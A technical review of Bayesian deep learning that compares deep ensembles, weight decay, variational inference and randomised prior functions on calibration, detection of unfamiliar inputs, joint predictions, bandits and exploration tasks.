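It is hard to express beliefs as a prior over weights, as the random classifiers of Wenzel and colleagues showed. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that a carelessly chosen prior is also a problem in theory, because it can lead a forecaster to accept bets that lose money on average. The alternative is to specify what the network's outputs should look like and derive the prior over weights from that.

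Tran and co-authors choose a Gaussian process whose random functions have a sensible size and smoothness, then adjust the variances of the weight prior until networks with weights drawn from it produce similar functions. In the wide network of an earlier section, a prior variance of 1 for each of 20,000 output weights gave functions with a standard deviation of 141. Matching a target standard deviation of 1 would reduce that variance to about 1/20,000. They then sample the posterior as usual, and report large gains over standard priors and over other approximate Bayesian methods. Because those gains rely on sampling, they provide little evidence about the methods that Cheng and colleagues tested, which need less computation.

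Rudner and co-authors instead change the objective of variational inference, which usually penalises the distance between the approximate posterior and the prior over weights. Their objective penalises the distance between the distributions over outputs that these two produce at a chosen set of inputs, which can include unfamiliar ones where predictions should be uncertain. In linear regression the two distances are equal, because each weight setting gives a different function. In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function, so the new objective removes a penalty on weight differences that don't affect predictions.

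In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) use a prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs, which expresses the belief that the labels contain little noise. The natural density for this prior goes to infinity as a predicted probability approaches zero, so they cap it. Sampling at T = 1 with the capped prior nearly matches the performance of a cold posterior. An explicit prior can therefore provide part of the benefit of cooling, but this result does not show that it beats a tuned ensemble.

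### Learned priors

Fortuin and colleagues train networks and then choose a prior that resembles the trained weights, which is an informal way of learning a prior. They use the same data for the prior and the likelihood, though only to choose the general shape of the prior. More systematic methods take the information from elsewhere. Sam and co-authors (2024) build domain knowledge into the prior over weights. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a prior from a collection of related datasets, together with a second model that maps each dataset directly to an approximate posterior. The learned prior captures what the datasets have in common, which should help most when a new dataset is small.

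Cheng and colleagues mentioned both kinds of learned prior, along with the functional priors of Tran and co-authors, as cases where their conclusion about simple priors might not hold, but they did not test any of these priors against weight decay. A network trained from scratch would be too weak a baseline for learned priors, because anyone with enough related data to learn a prior could also pretrain a network on it and fine-tune with weight decay, or with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. That penalty is a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights.

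## Benchmarks of calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Most comparisons between ensembles and Bayesian neural networks score predictions one label at a time, on likelihood, calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In most of them, ensembles outperform the approximate posteriors that practitioners have enough compute to use. How much weight decay contributes to this advantage is harder to determine, because researchers have often tuned the prior but not the weight decay, or tuned neither.

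### Benchmarks from 2017 to 2023

Guo and co-authors found in 2017 that modern image classifiers were overconfident. As they increased the weight decay of a deep network, its calibration kept improving well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Choosing λ by accuracy therefore tends to give too little weight decay for the best calibration.

They also popularised temperature scaling, which leaves the trained weights alone. It divides the network's outputs by one number before converting them to probabilities, and picks the number that gives the best likelihood on held-out data. In a two-class network, an output of 4 means a probability of 0.98, and dividing it by 2 lowers the probability to 0.88. The predicted label never changes. (This temperature is unrelated to the posterior temperature of the previous section.)

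In 2019, Ovadia and co-authors compared methods on images, text and advertising clicks as the test data moved further from the training data. Ensembles performed best on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling helped on familiar data but fell behind as the shift grew. Variational inference did well on small images but was hard to train on anything larger. Also in 2019, Filos and co-authors found that ensembles predicted better than single networks and gave accurate uncertainty estimates on an early version of the eye-disease task from the first section.

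Ashukha and co-authors argued in 2020 that comparing methods by likelihood can mislead, since a method may score poorly only because its probabilities need rescaling. They rescaled the probabilities of every method, then calculated how many independently trained networks an ensemble needs to match each one. An ensemble of only a few networks matched many of the elaborate methods.

Seligmann and co-authors (2023) tested many methods on real datasets in which the test data come from different hospitals, cameras or users than the training data. Ensembling usually helped, including when the members were Bayesian approximations. It gave little benefit for fine-tuned language models, probably because members that start from the same pretrained weights end up too similar to correct each other's errors. On these models, variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, and a Gaussian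 fitted to the weights that training passes through was the best calibrated.

### Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) presents a software package of uncertainty methods and compares 23 of them on photographs. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith et al., 2025) trains small networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which otherwise takes a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (Fan, Gagne et al., 2025) forecasts from satellite images whether a thunderstorm will form 10 to 60 minutes later.

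The fourth comparison, in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, concerns tabular data. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on synthetic tables so that, given a new table of labelled rows, it can predict the label of another row without further training. The "prior" is the procedure that generates the synthetic tables, not a distribution over the network's weights.

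| Task | Ensemble size | Members' weight decay | Rival and the spread of its prior | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.0005 | Variational, 0.5 around zero | Taken from earlier work |
| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.01 | Variational, 0.05 around pretrained weights | Taken from earlier work |
| Atomic energies | 5 | Not in the search | Variational, 0.16 to 0.39 around zero | 60 trials per method |
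| Thunderstorms | 100 | Not stated | Variational, 1 around zero, or a tenth of each weight around trained weights | Strength of the zero-centred prior tuned at 10 minutes only |
| Tabular data | 8 (4 for the largest network) | 0.0001 | Variational with decay 0.0001; sampler with 1 around zero | Grid searches for every method |

The atomic and tabular comparisons searched the settings of both sides. In the atomic study, the search for the ensemble covered the learning rate and batch size, while the search for the variational networks also covered the width of the prior, the initial spread of the weights and the assumed noise. The photograph benchmark took its settings from earlier work, and on CIFAR-10 the ensemble and the variational network had different priors. With 45,000 training images, the ensemble's decay of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(45,000 × 0.0005) = 0.044, or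 a standard deviation of 0.21, less than half the variational network's 0.5. On ImageNet the decay pulled the weights towards zero, while the variational prior pulled them towards their pretrained values.

Ensembles and variational networks did not always receive equal computation. Fan and colleagues trained 100 networks for the ensemble but drew 100 samples from a single variational network. For the atomic energies, training on the full dataset took about as long for the ensemble (1.3 hours) as for two variational methods (1.2 and 0.9 hours). The tabular ensembles took at most 144,000 to 264,000 training steps in total, depending on network size, and the variational networks took 200,000 to 300,000.

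### Likelihood and error

Farris and colleagues used 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules, with networks of 2,642 and 38,105 weights. One variational method used an independent Gaussian for each weight, and the other, a radial version, drew its samples much closer to the mean weights. The error in the table is the root mean square error in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and lower is better in every column.

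| Data | Method | Error | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide, all | Ensemble | 9 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| | Independent Gaussians | 39 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| | Radial | 38 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| Oxide, one fifth | Ensemble | 291 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| | Independent Gaussians | 259 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| | Radial | 466 | 58 | 0.05 |
| Molecules | Ensemble | 15.2 | −4.3 | 0.14 |
| | Independent Gaussians | 13.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
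| | Radial | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The ensemble has the best likelihood on all three datasets. On the large oxide set, its error is also about a quarter of the other methods'. The variational networks have slightly lower errors than the ensemble on the molecules, as does the independent-Gaussian network on the small oxide set. The ensemble's uncertainty is also more useful for finding mistakes. On the molecules, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error is 0.44 for the ensemble, 0.15 for independent Gaussians and 0.11 for the radial version.

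Fan and colleagues scored the storm forecasts by how far they reduced the Brier score below that of a forecast that always predicts the average storm frequency. At a lead time of 10 minutes, every ensemble or Bayesian method beat a single network. The variational network with a standard normal prior did well at 10 minutes, the only lead time at which its settings were tuned, but scored below the single network at longer lead times. Those settings included giving the penalty for diverging from the prior a third of its proper weight, which amounts to tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3.

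Centring the prior on the trained weights repaired most of the damage. The prior's standard deviation for each weight was a tenth of the weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.05. A weight that training had left near zero could therefore hardly move. If the original network has small idle weights, this prior keeps them small in every sample, which avoids the noise that spoiled the HMC predictions on corrupted images. The centred prior gave about the same skill as dropout at test time and slightly more than the single network. An ensemble of 100 networks with dropout switched on was best at every lead time, with a skill score 8% to 20% above the single network's.

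The tabular results are gains in log-likelihood, measured against a different baseline for each method. Ensembles improved on their average member by 1.7% to 3.1% across all network sizes, with both 1,000 and 10,000 rows of context. The variational networks used IVON, the method with an Adam-like update that Cheng and colleagues also tested. Averaging these networks' predictions over sampled weights improved on predicting with the mean weights by 0.2% to 2.5% at 1,000 rows, and the largest network gained least. Averaging gave no improvement at 10,000 rows, which is more than were used in pretraining.

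Sampling in the neighbourhood of each ensemble member added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's score, and each prediction took ten times as much computation because each chain kept ten samples. A second sampler either barely moved or made the predictions worse, despite an extensive search of its settings. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* concludes that a plain ensemble delivers most of the attainable gain for the same amount of computation at inference. The exact share is uncertain because the baselines differ, but sampling added little beyond the ensemble.

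### Calibration error and confident mistakes

The radial network in the atomic study has the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.05, but a very poor likelihood score of 58. Calibration error measures how often the truth falls inside the stated intervals and ignores how far outside it falls. If one structure in a hundred has an error 100 times its stated standard deviation, it adds 100²/2 = 5,000 to the summed likelihood score and 50 to the average, but changes the share of structures inside their intervals by only about one percentage point. Farris and colleagues attribute the score of 58 to a few very large errors with very small stated uncertainties. They conclude that the ensemble has the best calibration overall, but the radial network has lower calibration error on the oxide data at both sizes.

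Rahaman and Thiery argued in 2021 that ensembling need not improve calibration. For any input, the highest probability in the averaged prediction is at most the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members favour different labels. Averaging therefore lowers confidence, while it usually raises accuracy. If each member is 90% accurate and 90% confident on average, and the ensemble is 92% accurate, the ensemble's average confidence is still at most 90%, so it is underconfident by at least two points.

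If the members are instead 95% confident, averaging moves the ensemble's confidence closer to its accuracy. Much of the calibration gain that people credit to ensembles may therefore come from correcting overconfident members, which temperature scaling can do for a single network. Rahaman and Thiery recommended averaging the predictions first and then fitting the temperature to the average.

The Brier score for storm forecasts splits into reliability, which is calibration, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with many storms from occasions with few. Fan and colleagues found that dropout at test time improved reliability for both a single network and the ensemble, but the ensemble's advantage in resolution was nearly the same with and without dropout. Temperature scaling cannot provide this advantage. It moves all forecasts towards one half, or all away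 from it, without changing their order, so it cannot distinguish two occasions that the network gives the same forecast.

### Photographs of unfamiliar things

Hofman and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well networks detected unfamiliar inputs, testing them on objects similar to the training classes and then on very different pictures. For example, networks trained on ImageNet had to flag textures and photographs of wild species as unfamiliar.

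| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Variational network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, interval score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
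| Ten variational networks, ten priors | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Feature density | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

The variational network is no better than a single ordinary network in any column and is clearly worse on CIFAR-10. The theory of Odgers and colleagues suggests this result, because too much uncertainty on familiar inputs and too little on unfamiliar ones both narrow the gap that AUROC measures.

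The Laplace approximation is the strongest evidence for a prior-based method here. On ImageNet it matches the ensemble but requires training one network instead of ten. The ensemble was at a disadvantage there, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and only the randomness of training made them differ. On CIFAR-10 the Laplace approximation does slightly worse than the network it started from.

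The way of scoring disagreement matters about as much as the choice between these methods. The "interval score" row uses the same ten trained networks as the row above it. The score takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label, then subtracts the lowest entropy of any prediction within those bounds from the highest. Suppose nine of ten members give a label 0.9 and one gives it 0.1. The usual epistemic score is 0.15, because the one that disagrees has only a tenth of the weight. The interval score is 0.37, the same as if the members had split evenly. On CIFAR-10, switching to the interval score raised the AUROC for very different pictures from 0.928 to 0.952, more than the gain from one network to ten.

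Ten variational networks, each trained with a different prior width, did as well on ImageNet as the ensemble with the interval score, but no better than a single network on CIFAR-10, where the widths ran from 0.1 to 3. This method needs as many training runs as an ensemble, so its ImageNet result supports combining variational inference with ensembling more than it supports the prior.

The feature density method fits a Gaussian to each class in the last hidden layer of one specially trained network and flags inputs in regions of low density. Gillis and Trappenberg rate such methods among the best at detection given how little computation they need. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but on ImageNet the method is far worse than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the training data.

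Hofman and colleagues also let each classifier abstain on the cases it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining cases over all abstention rates. On ImageNet, a single network scored 0.927, the variational network 0.930 and the ensemble 0.935. These small differences suggest that a single network's confidence already separates its correct predictions from its mistakes quite well. Ensembles have a larger advantage on inputs from outside the training classes.

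Disagreement between ensemble members does not guarantee cautious forecasts. Fan and colleagues mapped the networks' storm forecasts for two scenes in South Dakota. The ensembles gave a probability above 0.6 to one storm that formed in clear skies, while the single network and the variational network with the trained-weight prior gave it less than 0.3. The ensembles also gave high probabilities to stretches of clear sky where no storm formed, and the other two mostly did not. Only about 9% of the no-storm training examples came from random places, and the rest lay next to storms, so ordinary clear sky was somewhat unfamiliar to all the networks. Two scenes are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

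### Scarce data and the missing penalty

The variational networks showed their clearest advantage in the atomic study when trained on the smaller dataset. Farris and colleagues also had the networks predict the forces on the atoms. With all the data, the root mean square force error was 0.37 electronvolts per ångström for the ensemble, 0.71 for independent Gaussians and 0.58 for the radial version. With a fifth of the data, the ensemble did worst, at 2.64 against 1.65 and 1.43. It still had the lowest average absolute error, 0.40, so its higher root mean square error comes from a few very bad predictions.

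Farris and colleagues credit the prior's regularisation for the variational networks' better force predictions. That is plausible, but it is a weak argument for Bayesian averaging, because those predictions come from a single network at the mean weights, since averaging over sampled weights made them worse. A single regularised network thus beat an ensemble whose hyperparameter search did not include weight decay. Ensemble members with tuned weight decay might have closed the gap, but Farris and colleagues did not test this.

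Active learning puts the methods in a similar position. A network starts with few labels, picks the examples it is most uncertain about, receives their labels and trains again. Hofman and colleagues report the accuracy averaged over the rounds, here with each method choosing by its total uncertainty:

| Data | One network, random choice | Ensemble of 10 | Variational network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.843 | 0.784 |
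| Letters, tabular | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| Synthetic, tabular | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.435 |

On the synthetic table, neither method beat choosing at random. The variational network, which had about a million weights, scored 0.435. This may be because, as Odgers and colleagues describe, a network with independent Gaussians over its weights learns almost nothing when it has many more weights than examples. The networks in the tabular ensemble were also trained without weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lead comes mostly from its better predictions. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, it matched a single network that chose the examples where its scores for the top two labels were closest.

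### One larger network instead of several

Abe et al. (2022) argued that a single larger network can match an ensemble in accuracy, robustness to shift and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They found that diversity among an ensemble's members did not explain how well it detects unfamiliar data, and that its improvements closely followed those of a larger single model. If that is right, an ensemble outperforms its individual members because it has more weights in total, rather than because it resembles an integral over a posterior.

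The tabular results support much of this. With 1,000 rows of context, an ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the next size up. Eight networks of 2 million weights each (16 million in total) performed about as well as one with 7.5 million. At full scale, with 27.5 million weights per network, the eight members were rated between 1460 and 1514 on a chess-style scale, and their ensemble reached 1552. The official single model is rated 1575, and the difference is within the margin of error. It trained for 3.6 times as many steps as each member, but the whole ensemble used about three times as much computation.

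The same experiments also support using ensembles. The full-size ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets. The gain in log-likelihood stayed between 0.7% and 0.9% through all three stages of training, even though every member kept improving. The ensemble also beat its best single member, chosen after the fact, on 27 of the 38 classification datasets. Longer training therefore did not make the networks' predictions agree, and an ensemble could still improve on whichever network a developer had.

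Synthetic tables are effectively unlimited, and with unlimited data the posterior over the weights concentrates on the best settings, whatever the prior or the weight decay. The samplers and the variational method therefore needed an artificial limit on how many tables to count. Separately trained members still disagreed when data was plentiful. Beyond roughly 10,000 training tables, the share of predictions on which two small networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%, while the part of the error due to limited data kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of tables.

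More data barely reduces this disagreement between training runs, so most of it is not epistemic uncertainty. It probably comes from where each run happened to end. It still shows which inputs benefit from averaging, but it is not the width of a posterior.

### Weight decay switched on and off

None of the four recent comparisons tests the same ensemble with and without weight decay. Pearce and colleagues ran that test on small networks and found that weight decay made the ensemble less confident on colour photographs and more confident on random noise.

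The closest comparison in the newer work is DARE, which Hofman and colleagues included in their CIFAR-10 experiments. DARE reverses weight decay by rewarding large weights as long as the network still fits the training data, so that predictions break down on unfamiliar inputs and the ensemble members disagree there. Its AUROC was 0.879 for similar objects and 0.914 for very different pictures, compared with 0.901 and 0.928 for an ordinary ensemble of the same size and 0.872 and 0.912 for a single network. Rewarding large weights thus removed most of the ordinary ensemble's improvement over a single network.

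This result comes from one dataset, with settings taken from earlier work, and the loss differs from the ordinary training loss in more than the direction in which it pulls the weights. The result still agrees with Pearce and colleagues' result on colour photographs. Pictures of real scenes vary in much the same directions as the training photographs, so idle weights have little effect on the network's output for them. The unfamiliar inputs did not include random noise.

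The best weight decay also depends on whether a network will be used alone or in an ensemble. Guo and co-authors' result supports strong decay for a single network, because strong decay lowers confidence towards accuracy. By the inequality behind Rahaman and Thiery's objection, an ensemble is calibrated only if its members are, on average, somewhat overconfident. The best decay is therefore probably weaker for ensemble members than for a single network, and copying λ from a single-network recipe may leave an ensemble underconfident. Choosing λ by the likelihood of the averaged prediction would avoid this, but it requires training a whole ensemble for each value of λ.

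## Tasks that need joint predictions

Two forecasters with very different knowledge can give the same probability for each label on its own, so they get the same one-label scores described in the previous section. The difference appears in their joint predictions, and it matters most when someone has to decide what to try next.

### One coin in two states of knowledge

Suppose one forecaster believes a coin is fair, and another believes it is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so they get the same score on it. But the first gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, while the second gives it 0.5. If ten heads come up, the negative log-likelihood of the sequence is 6.9 for the first forecaster and 0.69 for the second.

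*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of coins to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose a player wins a point for every head in ten tosses. Before each toss, the player chooses between a fair coin and one that is either two-headed or two-tailed. The best plan is to toss the uncertain coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. This earns an average of 0.5 points from the first toss and either 9 or 4.5 from the other nine, for an overall average of 7.25. A player who believes both coins are fair expects 5 points from any plan and has no reason to experiment.

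An ensemble of M networks makes a joint prediction by multiplying each member's probabilities for the labels and then averaging the products:

p(y₁, …, yₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ pₘ(yₜ | xₜ)

If the two members of an ensemble give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble's probability is 0.5 for heads on one flip and (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰)/2 = 0.17 for ten heads in ten flips. If both members give heads a probability of 0.5, the probability of ten heads is 0.001. A single network treats the labels as independent, whatever its weight decay. An ensemble improves on this only if its members disagree, and weight decay removes much of their disagreement in directions that the data don't determine.

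### Randomised prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to keep ensemble members different where data are absent. The procedure for each member is:

1. Draw the starting weights of a network f.
2. Make a private version of the training data, either by adding noise to the labels or by taking a random resample of the examples, which statisticians call a bootstrap.
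3. Draw a second network p at random and freeze it. This is the prior function.
4. Train f so that the sum f + p fits the private data.
5. Predict with f + p.

Suppose a training example has the label 2, and the prior functions of two ensemble members output 0.7 and −1.1 for it. Without label noise, training brings the members' trainable networks to 1.3 and 3.1, so both members predict 2. Far from the data, training does not make the trainable networks cancel the prior functions, so the members generally give different predictions.

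The method still uses weight decay. Osband and colleagues show that, in linear regression, a prior function is equivalent to an anchor if f has an ordinary L2 penalty. A member's weight is w = a + u, where a is the prior function's frozen weight and u is trainable. Penalizing u² therefore penalizes (w − a)², so weight decay pulls w towards its random draw a instead of towards zero.

In a nonlinear network, anchoring the weights and adding a prior function are no longer equivalent. Osband and colleagues prefer the prior function because a network has far fewer outputs than weights, so prior beliefs are easier to enforce on the outputs. Anchoring to the starting weights also means that those weights have to both express a prior and make training work.

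In a small regression problem, noisy data alone do not give an ensemble enough uncertainty. The inputs are eleven points from −1 to 1, and every label is 0 except the last, which is 5. An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights has almost no uncertainty anywhere. Bootstrapping makes the members disagree to the right of the data, because some resamples omit the last point. To the left, they still agree because the nearby labels are 0 in every resample.

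### The Neural Testbed

The testbed of Osband, Wen and colleagues evaluates joint predictions on synthetic problems whose true probabilities it can calculate. Each problem starts with a random network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 2,800 weights. This network generates between 1 and 1,000 training examples, with one of three noise levels. The testbed trains each method on the examples, then computes the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the method's predictions, both for one test label and for ten labels jointly.

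Weight decay was tuned enough to make this comparison fair. For single networks and ensembles, Osband, Wen and colleagues tried seven L2 strengths from 0.0001 to 100 and two ways of scaling them. Both ways reduce the penalty in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, as a fixed Gaussian prior requires when the loss is averaged over examples. They also tried ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 networks. Larger ensembles did better, but the gains beyond ten members were within the margin of error. For every method, they chose the settings that minimised the one-label divergence plus a tenth of the ten-label divergence.

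| Method | Accuracy | Divergence, one label | Divergence, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout at test time | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

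The one-label column barely separates the methods. In the ten-label column, the ordinary ensemble closes only 3% of the gap between one network and Langevin sampling, and the ensemble with prior functions closes 84%. (A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into the weights of another network. This one also had a frozen random prior.)

If a method treats labels as independent, its ten-label divergence should be about ten times its one-label divergence. This holds to within 7% for the first four methods in the table, so their joint predictions contain almost no information about how one unknown label relates to another.

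The Langevin sampler used an independent Gaussian prior over the weights, the same prior that an L2 penalty represents, and had no prior functions. Its advantage over the weight-decayed ensemble therefore comes mainly from sampling the posterior instead of collecting its modes. The sampler needed 500,000 training batches per problem, orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

The size of the gain from prior functions depends on a favourable setup. The ensemble's frozen networks came from the same process that generated the data, so its prior was correct. The hypermodel, whose prior networks were smaller, with 10 units per layer, did less well. Osband, Wen and colleagues also changed the generating network's activation function and varied its width from 5 to 100 units. The ranking by joint predictions hardly changed, but all these variants are small random networks. The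 gain was largest with few training examples, and with only two inputs, 100 examples is already a lot.

### Prior functions, bootstrapping and real images

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a similar comparison on testbed problems with up to 100 inputs and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared plain ensembles, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping, in which each member ignores a random share of the examples.

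When each point has many input features, ten random test points lie so far apart that knowing one point's label barely helps predict another's, and the joint score adds little to the one-label score. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore picked two test points at random and drew all ten from those two, with repeats, which is like tossing two coins several times each.

| Problem | One label at a time | Ten labels together |
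|---|---|---|
| Testbed, settings tuned for each problem | No ensemble clearly beats one network | Prior functions help a lot, bootstrapping adds nothing |
| Testbed, one setting for all problems | No ensemble clearly beats one network | Bootstrapping with prior functions is best |
| Testbed, a quarter of the examples in one class mislabelled | All three ensembles about equal | Prior functions help, bootstrapping helps further |
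| CIFAR-10, 100 members | Prior functions add nothing to the plain ensemble | Prior functions help a lot |
| CIFAR-10, a quarter of the images in five classes mislabelled, 10 members | Light bootstrapping helps | Prior functions add almost nothing, light bootstrapping helps |

Bootstrapping helped most when some labels were less reliable than others. This agrees with the linear analysis, in which random anchors alone cannot match the posterior if the data are more informative in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10, a bootstrap that dropped half the images made a ten-member ensemble's predictions worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that the ensemble was too small and the labels too clean for bootstrapping to help.

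The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence that prior functions can work without a matched prior. Each prior function was a small random convolutional network, which does not resemble the way photographs get their labels. The weight decay coefficient was 30 divided by the number of training images, or 0.0006 for the full training set. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned it on the plain ensemble and used it for every method, so the plain ensemble was not at a disadvantage.

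But the CIFAR-10 scores average over training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images, and prior functions helped more on the smaller sets. Most practitioners who train an image classifier have more than 1,000 images. The advantage was also smaller with 10 members than with 100. Prior functions also require setting the scale of the frozen network, though performance on the testbed was not very sensitive to the scale as long as it was roughly right.

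### Choosing actions with an ensemble

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. Thompson sampling is a common strategy in which the agent draws one model at random from its approximate posterior in each round and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model. With an ensemble, it draws one member.

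In the game with two coins, suppose half the members predict that the uncertain coin always lands heads and the other half that it always lands tails. Thompson sampling then tries the uncertain coin with probability one half on each toss until it has seen the result once. Over ten tosses this earns 7.0 points on average, close to the best possible 7.25.

Osband, Wen and colleagues built a harder bandit from the testbed. It has 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and a random network determines the chance that each action gives a reward. Over 50,000 rounds, an agent's regret correlated strongly with its ten-label score on the testbed but not significantly with its one-label score. They left out Langevin sampling because retraining it as the data grew would have taken too much computation. The rewards come from random networks, so the caveat about matched priors applies here too.

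Dwaracherla and colleagues tested ensembles on a linear bandit with four actions, some with noisier rewards than others. In a linear model, the members of a plain weight-decayed ensemble are identical, so the agent always takes the action that currently looks best and may never discover a better one. The plain ensemble had by far the highest regret, even though the researchers tuned every method to minimise regret. Adding prior functions reduced regret a great deal, and bootstrapping reduced it further.

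### Exploration over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so a reward may depend on a long sequence of correct choices. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested agents on such a problem, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the only reward, 1 point, is at the bottom right. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell. With N = 20, an agent that acts at random finds the reward about once in a million episodes.

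Until then, an agent receives only zero rewards and small penalties. Members of an ordinary ensemble can all learn to predict that no action will lead to a positive reward, and bootstrapping cannot add one that is not in the data. With prior functions, some member is likely to assign a high value to a cell the agent has never visited. The agent follows one randomly chosen member for each whole episode, so it can head for that cell over many steps.

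Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer compared three ensembles of 20 networks: one without a prior, one with an L2 penalty that pulls each network towards its own starting weights, and one with prior functions. All three learned faster than a single network that explores by occasionally taking random actions. Only the ensemble with prior functions kept solving the task as the grid grew, and the number of episodes it needed rose roughly as N³. Tuning the strength of the L2 penalty made little difference.

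The L2 version is a form of anchoring, so this result is evidence against anchored ensembles as well as ordinary weight decay. Osband and colleagues suggest that penalties on the weights may do little to control the outputs of a large network, but their networks had only 20 hidden units. The anchors were also the starting weights, which may be another reason for the result. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues later found that drawing the two separately works better.

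Whether a prior helps depends on how hard the reward is to find. Two studies used the same physical system, a pole hinged to a moving cart. In Osband and colleagues' version, the pole starts hanging down, moving the cart is penalised, and the agent earns a reward only when the pole is upright, steady and centred. Of four methods, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, used the standard version, in which the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. An anchored ensemble did no better than a regular one. It also earned about the same total reward as a single network that explored by taking random actions, though it learned more steadily.

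In the harder version, the agent ends up leaving the cart still and earning nothing if the scale of the prior function is too small, and needs more data to overcome the prior if the scale is too large. Osband and colleagues also tested prior functions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with hundreds of steps between rewards, and found that they could be critical to success there too. That experiment used far larger networks than the grid experiment, but only three random seeds.

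### A prior made of imaginary data

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) uses a single network instead of an ensemble and puts the prior on the data instead of the weights. Before each episode, the agent generates 50 imaginary experiences with random situations, actions and rewards. It then briefly trains a network on a randomly weighted mixture of these and its real experiences, and follows that network for the whole episode. New imaginary data in the next episode produce a different network.

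On the grid with N = 20, this agent needed 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions. Without the imaginary data, it never solved the task in ten runs of 10,000 episodes. A single network can therefore explore well if it has a prior that changes from episode to episode.

The ninefold difference between the two methods is harder to interpret, because some of the gain probably comes from a prior that suits this task particularly well. The imaginary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so places the agent has not visited look attractive on average. The random networks in the ensemble do not have this built-in optimism. Vashishtha also draws the imaginary situations from the real cells of the grid.

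Vashishtha also measured epistemic uncertainty, in nats, as the disagreement among ten models on 300 points arranged in a ring with an empty centre.

| Method | Empty centre | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Imaginary data | 1.41 | 0.18 |

The ordinary ensemble is also more uncertain in the gap, and its ratio of uncertainty between the centre and the ring is 4.8, higher than the 3.8 with prior functions. Without an exact posterior for comparison, we cannot tell from the table how much uncertainty is correct. Vashishtha's imaginary labels had a standard deviation of 1.5, while the true function stays between −1 and 1, so a large value in the centre partly results from that choice.

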